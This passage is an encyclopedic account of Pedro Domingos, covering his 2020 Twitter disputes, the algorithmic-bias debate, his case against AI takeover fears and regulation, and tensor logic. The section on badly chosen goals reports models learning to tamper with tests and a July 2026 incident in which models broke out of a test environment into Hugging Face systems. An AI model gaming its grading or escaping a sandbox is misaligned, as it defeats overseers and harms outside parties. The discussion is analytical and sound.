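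The argument then moved to the conference's name. The organizers had dropped the abbreviation NIPS after a campaign against the sexist jokes and racial slur associated with it. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech and a research director at Nvidia, had led a petition for the change. Domingos called the new name a terrible idea and said Anandkumar had bullied the board into accepting it. Anandkumar wrote that the field needed to get rid of extremists like him.

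On 11 December Domingos also began to tweet about Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team. Google managers had asked Gebru to retract a paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru said Google then fired her, while Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said she had resigned. Domingos took Dean's side. He wrote that Gebru had created "a toxic environment" at Google, and he used the phrase "deranged activists". The Daily Dot reported that he had no apparent inside knowledge.

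Katherine Heller, the conference's diversity and inclusion chair, told Domingos that he was violating its code of conduct. Later that evening, four leaders of the Allen School, his former department, issued a statement, which the Seattle technology site GeekWire printed in full. They objected to his "belittling individuals and downplaying valid concerns over ethics in AI", and most strongly to the word "deranged". They had asked him to make clear that he spoke only for himself. Ed Lazowska, one of the four, told GeekWire that Domingos was within his rights to tweet but had not met the school's standards for respectful discussion. Daniel Lowd, his former doctoral student, publicly disavowed the comments.

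Domingos accused the school of "cowering before the Twitter mob" and said it should have defended his right to voice his opinions. Stuart Reges, who taught computer science there, agreed. Oren Etzioni, another emeritus professor from the department, considered it "absolutely essential" to think about the ethical effects of AI research, but found it hard to dispute what Domingos said about online attacks and the refusal to allow free debate.

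Meanwhile, Anandkumar had published a list of people who had liked Domingos's posts, to "establish accountability on social media". Many people objected, including some on the list. Anandkumar deleted the list, closed her Twitter account and posted a public apology. NeurIPS announced that it would not tolerate statements or actions that violated its code of conduct.

### Can an algorithm be biased?

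Domingos set out his case the following week in an essay for The Spectator, *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence*. He accepted that data and data scientists can be biased. But he argued that learning algorithms are mathematical formulas that contain nothing about race or gender, and can no more be prejudiced than the equation of a straight line, y = ax + b. "Debiasing" an algorithm, he wrote, means adding a bias in favour of certain groups, which makes it perform worse. A credit card company, for example, might reject better-qualified applicants to accept equal numbers of men and women.

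The statistician Andrew Gelman answered Domingos on his blog in *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms* (2020). If x is biased, he wrote, then ax + b is biased too. For example, a lender might score applicants by the formula 2x + 10, where x is years of work experience. An applicant with 20 years should score 50, but if the records miss five of those years, the applicant scores 40, even though nothing is wrong with the formula. Adding the five years back would remove the bias, but in practice nobody knows the exact size of the error. Gelman therefore agreed with Domingos that attempts at debiasing can make matters worse. But because people had chosen the structure and inputs of existing systems, he thought Domingos was wrong to be so confident that those systems were unbiased.

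The two were partly discussing different things. "Algorithm" can mean the general procedure for learning from data or the trained program that results. The procedure may contain nothing about race or gender, but the trained program makes the decisions and can reproduce any bias in its data. "Debiasing" is also ambiguous. Forcing equal results on groups that really differ in what the program predicts makes it less accurate, as Domingos argued, but correcting a faulty measurement can improve its accuracy.

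Domingos had been more favourable to such corrections in 2015, when he told Fast Forward Labs that social biases could creep into algorithms. He said the "good news" was that people could adjust the algorithms to counter biases against minorities.

### Arguments about conduct

Fifty academics sent an open letter to Communications of the ACM on 8 January 2021 about what they called repressive actions against scientific debate. *An Open Letter to the Communications of the ACM* lists Domingos and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson among the first signatories.

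Later that month Domingos gave his version of the dispute in a Quillette essay, *Beating Back Cancel Culture* (2021). Without naming Anandkumar, he wrote that the leader of the "mob" had called him a "shameful bigot" and a "soulless troll" and had urged NeurIPS to ban him. He had suffered no formal professional consequences. He advised others in his position to refuse to apologize, avoid insults, mock their opponents "mercilessly" and goad them into overreaching.

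His most contentious advice was to pressure opponents through their employers. He wrote that investors and customers had done this to Anandkumar's company, and he had "no doubt" that an ultimatum from the company had led to her apology. Anandkumar, however, said she left Twitter because of concern for her own safety and her family's anxiety. Domingos anticipated the objection that he was copying his opponents' methods. He answered that they punished people for their views, whereas he wanted to stop bullying, which was wrong whatever the bully believed.

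Gebru complained about the effect of Domingos's tweets. In *Timnit Gebru was fired from Google — then the harassers arrived* (2021), The Verge reported that anonymous accounts had sent her racist abuse for months. It did not attribute any of the messages to Domingos, but Gebru said that he and others "hide behind civility and enable the trolls". In January he had shared an attack on her from an account whose owner claimed to work at Google. Google told The Verge that no such person worked there.

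Domingos told The Verge that he fought even small battles over speech because each restriction prepared the way for the next. He had grown up in Portugal, which moved from dictatorship to democracy in the 1970s. He argued that anyone with the power to decide which speech is harmful could use that power to install a tyranny.

The Allen School repudiated his views again in January 2022, after he tweeted about the hiring of women. The school called the tweet "meritless, sexist, inflammatory", according to GeekWire's *UW computer science department denounces retired professor's tweet on women hires*. Jeff Dean, whom Domingos had defended a year earlier, also condemned the tweet.

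## Views on AI risk, a satirical novel and tensor logic, 2018 to 2026

Domingos had long thought that people feared the wrong thing about AI. In 2015 he and his colleague Dan Weld suggested in the campus newspaper that fear of machines taking over the world was greatly exaggerated (UW CSE, 2015). He told Kwang (2018), a reporter for Channel NewsAsia, that computers had already taken over the world and that "the real problem is that they are too stupid".

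### The case against a machine takeover

Domingos explained in a 2018 *Scientific American* essay, "Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them", why he thought AI was unlikely to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

Domingos begins by denying that AI systems have a will of their own. He defines AI as the ability to solve hard problems, which requires neither consciousness nor free will. He argues that people imagine AI has these traits partly because films show robots as humans in disguise. When a person asks a program for the shortest route to the airport, the program can choose only which streets to take to the destination the person has set.

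He also assumes the goal stays the same while the system learns. The route program gets better at choosing streets and discards any solution that doesn't bring it closer to the airport.

People can then check whether the result is what they wanted and whether the system stays within limits such as the rules of the road.

Domingos expected progress to level off because physics limits the power of any computer, and he argued that in some respects those limits were not far away. He was responding to the idea of a "singularity", popularized by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in which each generation of machines builds a better one. Domingos thought the day when AI could do every human task was "still very distant, if it ever comes", and for the same reason he did not expect mass unemployment. Most Americans were farmers 200 years ago, and machines replaced nearly all of them without putting the population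 out of work.

He concluded that the main danger comes from the people who control AI. He expected criminals to use it and wanted "AI police" to catch them. He also thought an authoritarian government could exploit "digital doubles" to watch and restrain its citizens as never before. This was his new name for the personal models he had predicted in *The Master Algorithm*.

Domingos also admitted in the essay that AI systems tend to take instructions too literally and deliver what people asked for instead of what they wanted. He advised readers to think twice before telling a self-driving car to reach the airport on time at all costs.

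Domingos repeated his case when the subject became front-page news in 2023. That March, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Domingos opposed the pause in an episode of the London Futurists podcast, *Against pausing AI research, with Pedro Domingos*. In a post quoted by Calum Chace, one of the podcast's hosts, he dismissed the letter as an April Fools' joke. He also replied to Connor Leahy in a television interview on TRT World. Leahy had warned on the same programme that rogue AI could cause an apocalypse. Domingos described AI as a tool that could help solve global problems.

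In June 2023 he wrote in the Portuguese newspaper Expresso that he knew of no case in which AI had done damage by being too intelligent, but that the damage from AI with too little intelligence was "immeasurable" (quoted in English in *Professor at the UWashington says that the biggest risk of artificial intelligence* (2023)). He published the essays *No, the AI Sky Isn't Falling* (2023) and *AI's Greatest Risk Is Not Having Enough of It* (2024) on Medium. If he is right, pausing AI development would also harm people, such as patients whose tumours a weak program misses while a better one is delayed.

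### Badly chosen goals

Critics of this view can argue that machines might do harm without wanting power. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) retells the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison of humans to ants whose anthill stands on land that engineers are about to flood. The engineers have nothing against the ants but have other priorities. Skeptic describes a similar thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, in which a machine built to make paperclips runs out of raw material and starts using any other atoms it can reach.

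Bostrom's paperclip machine has the same fault as Domingos's car. Both do exactly what someone told them to do, but the machine does far more harm because it is far more capable. Staying switched on and acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal, so a system could seize power to achieve a goal that a person gave it.

Domingos argues in defence that people can check the results. Checking is easy for a route on a map, but much harder for a million lines of software or a plan that no human fully understands. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can state their goals correctly and supervise systems that are better at the task than they are.

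His premise about programmed goals also fits language models less well than route planners. Developers program a measure of success for training, and the trained model keeps whatever behavior earned high scores. If a company rewards a model for writing software that passes tests, the model may learn to tamper with the tests.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, raised this problem at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, as Forbes Australia reported that month in *"Sock puppets"*. He worried that training rewards high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. He told the audience he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to the article, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make these models possible, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected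 and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Christiano's account of training gives a specific reason to doubt that a model's goals are the ones its developers intended, though neither forecast proves that a takeover is coming.

An incident in July 2026 tested the premise that people can enforce limits on AI. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI was running an in-house cybersecurity test when its models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models could have done this without a will of their own, so the incident does not contradict Domingos on that point, but they did cross a boundary their developers had set. The damage is also hard to blame on too little intelligence, since a weaker model could not have broken into another company's systems.

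Recent progress has cast the most doubt on his forecast that machines able to do all human work were very distant. According to Brookings, many people in the AI industry expect larger models, more data and more computing power alone to produce such systems by 2030 or sooner. Domingos told the investment firm a16z that this belief in scale might be wrong. By late 2026, however, AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics and were writing most of the leading AI companies' code. His argument from physics is sound, but it shows only that progress must stop somewhere, and the limit could be far above human ability.

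His warning about misuse has held up well. But people can both misuse AI and lose control of it, so evidence of misuse doesn't count against the risk of losing control.

### Regulation

In August 2024 Domingos appeared on an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk titled *AI should NOT be regulated at all!* He called current efforts to regulate AI misguided and argued for developing AI faster. The title was blunter than some of his other statements. He published an essay that year called *There's Only One Good Way to Regulate AI*, and the AI police in his 2018 essay would also need laws to enforce. These police would pursue people who commit crimes with AI, whereas most proposals for AI regulation also put duties on the companies that build it.

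The computer scientist Ion Stoica, writing in Fortune (2026), called it practically impossible to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting before a general-purpose model's release. A test cannot cover a tool that someone invents a year later. Stoica still wanted regulation, but through continuous checks on how systems behave in real use, much as society supervises drivers and doctors.

The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) makes the more basic objection that doing nothing is also a decision. It compares waiting to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. It also rejects the idea that governments have only one chance to get the rules right. If they can correct a bad rule later, the risk of writing one is a weaker reason not to regulate.

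Domingos's own approach also depends on information, because police can act against the misuse of AI only if they find out about it, and companies may prefer to keep their failures quiet. OpenAI disclosed the July 2026 incident publicly and to the European Union's AI Office. LawAI contrasts this disclosure with assessments that US state laws may be poorly equipped for such events, though it also questions how reliably the European law will produce reports.

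### The novel 2040

In 2024, Random Noise Books published Domingos's novel *2040: A Silicon Valley Satire*, in which a start-up's AI called PresiBot runs for president of the United States. The premise fits his view of AI, since the trouble begins with people who want to hand power to a machine. The novel satirizes the technology industry and American politics, both of which he had already attacked in essays and on Twitter. He discussed using satire as cover for criticism on Machine Learning Street Talk.

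He has continued to write for general readers. His home page lists *Is AI a Danger to Democracy?* (2024) and an essay for the Financial Times, *How to Build the Next Internet Economy* (2025).

### Tensor logic

Domingos also continued the research behind *The Master Algorithm*, which aimed to combine the different schools of machine learning. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, a 2020 preprint, he argued that a neural network trained by small repeated adjustments is mathematically close to a program that stores its training examples and compares new cases with them. Two cases count as similar if the same adjustments during training would have changed the network's output for both.

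In *Tensor Logic*, Domingos (2025) next proposed a programming language that expresses both rules and neural networks as equations between tensors. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as a list, which has one index, a table, which has two, or a video, which has four (time, height, width and colour). Programmers build most neural networks in Python, using libraries that handle learning well but do not support logical reasoning. Older languages such as Prolog can reason but cannot learn, and they become slow on large problems. In Markov logic, inference takes too long.

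The proposal depends on two observations. The first is that a relation between things is a table of zeros and ones. Suppose Ana and Bea are sisters, and Bea is Carl's mother. In the table for "is a sister of", each row stands for a sister and each column for the person whose sister she is.

| Sister | Ana | Bea | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bea | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carl | 0 | 0 | 0 |

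The table for "is a parent of" has a single 1.

| Parent | Ana | Bea | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bea | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Carl | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other observation is that applying a logical rule amounts to multiplying such tables. The rule here is "if x is y's sister and y is z's parent, then x is z's aunt". As an equation, it is

A(x,z) = H( Σ S(x,y) × P(y,z) )

S, P and A are the tables for sister, parent and aunt. The sum Σ runs over every person y who might connect x to z. H is a threshold that turns any positive number into 1 and leaves 0 as it is.

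To find out whether Ana is Carl's aunt, the program tries each person as the link:

- through Ana: 0 × 0 = 0
- through Bea: 1 × 1 = 1
- through Carl: 0 × 0 = 0

The sum is 1, so Ana is Carl's aunt. All the other entries in the aunt table are 0. The threshold matters when there is more than one link. Under a rule that connects any two people with a friend in common, a pair with two such friends would get a 2, which the threshold turns into a 1, meaning "true".

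Neural networks use the same operation with other numbers. In an example from the paper, an artificial neuron has the inputs 0, 1, 1 and 0 and the weights 0.2, 1.9, −0.7 and 3. Multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results gives 1.2, which the threshold turns into 1. Domingos shows that about a dozen tensor equations can describe a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The calculation that shows how to adjust each weight during learning is also a set of tensor equations.

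Tables of zeros and ones waste space. For example, a table of friendships among a million people has a trillion cells, nearly all of them zeros. Domingos suggests either storing such tables in database software, which keeps only the ones, or compressing them into smaller tables, which causes occasional errors.

### Reasoning with similar things

The compressed version represents each object by an embedding, which is a list of numbers. In the simplest case the numbers are random, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results then gives exactly 1 for an object with itself and about 0 for two different objects.

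A program can store a set of objects by adding their lists together. To check whether Ana is in the set, it multiplies the total by Ana's list in the same way. The result is close to 1 if she is in the set and close to 0 if she isn't, so the program counts her as a member if the result is above ½. The typical error is √(N/D), where N is the number of objects in the set and D is the length of the lists. For 10 objects and lists of 1,000 numbers, this is 0.1, and mistakes are very rare. For 100 objects it is about 0.32, and the program needs longer lists to stay reliable. Domingos extends the method to relations and rules, so that a program can draw conclusions without unpacking the tables.

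If the program learns the embeddings from data, similar objects get similar lists, and a fact about one lends some support to the same conclusion about the other. A temperature setting controls how far this goes. At high temperatures, the program reasons by analogy. Domingos argues that at zero it draws only conclusions that follow logically from its facts and rules, whereas large language models can invent things even at their lowest temperature. He describes tensor logic as immune to such hallucinations when the temperature is low enough.

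At zero temperature, the formula he gives for this turns every positive number into 1, so even a slight similarity would count as complete. A cut-off above zero, like the ½ in the simpler case, would avoid this. Even then, the guarantee covers only the reasoning, so a program with a false fact or a bad rule can still reach a false conclusion.

Tensor logic does not solve the old problem of slow inference either. It can express standard probability models, but computing exact answers may require a program exponentially larger than the model, and in those cases Domingos uses approximations. The paper reports no experiments.

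### The first implementation

Shah and Zadrozny (2026), of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, published the first open-source implementation of tensor logic, along with three experiments, in *Implementing Tensor Logic*. They thank Domingos for his encouragement and feedback.

Their first experiment used pure logic. They took 1,972 people from the Bible with 1,727 parent-child links and repeatedly applied the rule that a parent's ancestors are also the child's ancestors. After 74 rounds the program had found all 33,945 ancestor links, including 821 descendants of Adam, and further rounds added none. This confirms that the multiplication works as a logical rule, which the mathematics already guaranteed. The calculation took 163 seconds, but the researchers did not compare this with the time for an ordinary logic program.

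The second experiment tested learned embeddings. Shah and Zadrozny trained a model on 245 facts linking capitals to countries and 245 linking countries to regions, such as "Tokyo is the capital of Japan" and "Japan is in Asia". They then asked it which continent a capital was in, which requires both kinds of fact. The model was right for all seven cities they list, including Tokyo and King Edward Point in the Antarctic region, but seven is a small sample of the 245 capitals in the data.

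The third experiment was much larger. It used FB15k-237, a standard collection of facts about 14,541 people, places and other things, with 237 kinds of relation between them. The program receives a fact with one of the two related things missing and ranks all 14,541 possible answers. It scores 1 if the right answer comes first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on, and the researchers average these scores.

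| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| TransE, a simple older method | about 0.29 |
| Tensor logic | 0.307 |
| RotatE, a more complex method | 0.34 |
| Best recent method | 0.478 |

Shah and Zadrozny were checking that the method works, not aiming for a record. To test whether it could also combine facts at this scale, they removed 2,000 direct links from the training data, so that only two-step paths connected the same things. They then had the program recover 1,000 of the missing links by multiplying the tables for the two steps. It scored 0.335 and ranked the right answer first in 24% of cases. The higher score does not mean that two steps work better than one, because the researchers chose only questions with a two-step path. They also ran no other method on these questions, so it is unclear how good the result is.

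All three experiments used fixed sets of relations, and the chains in the embedding tests had only two steps. Shah and Zadrozny leave to future work longer and more complex questions, databases with millions of entries and learning new relations. They did not build a language model in tensor logic or measure hallucinations, so Domingos's most ambitious claim for tensor logic remains untested.
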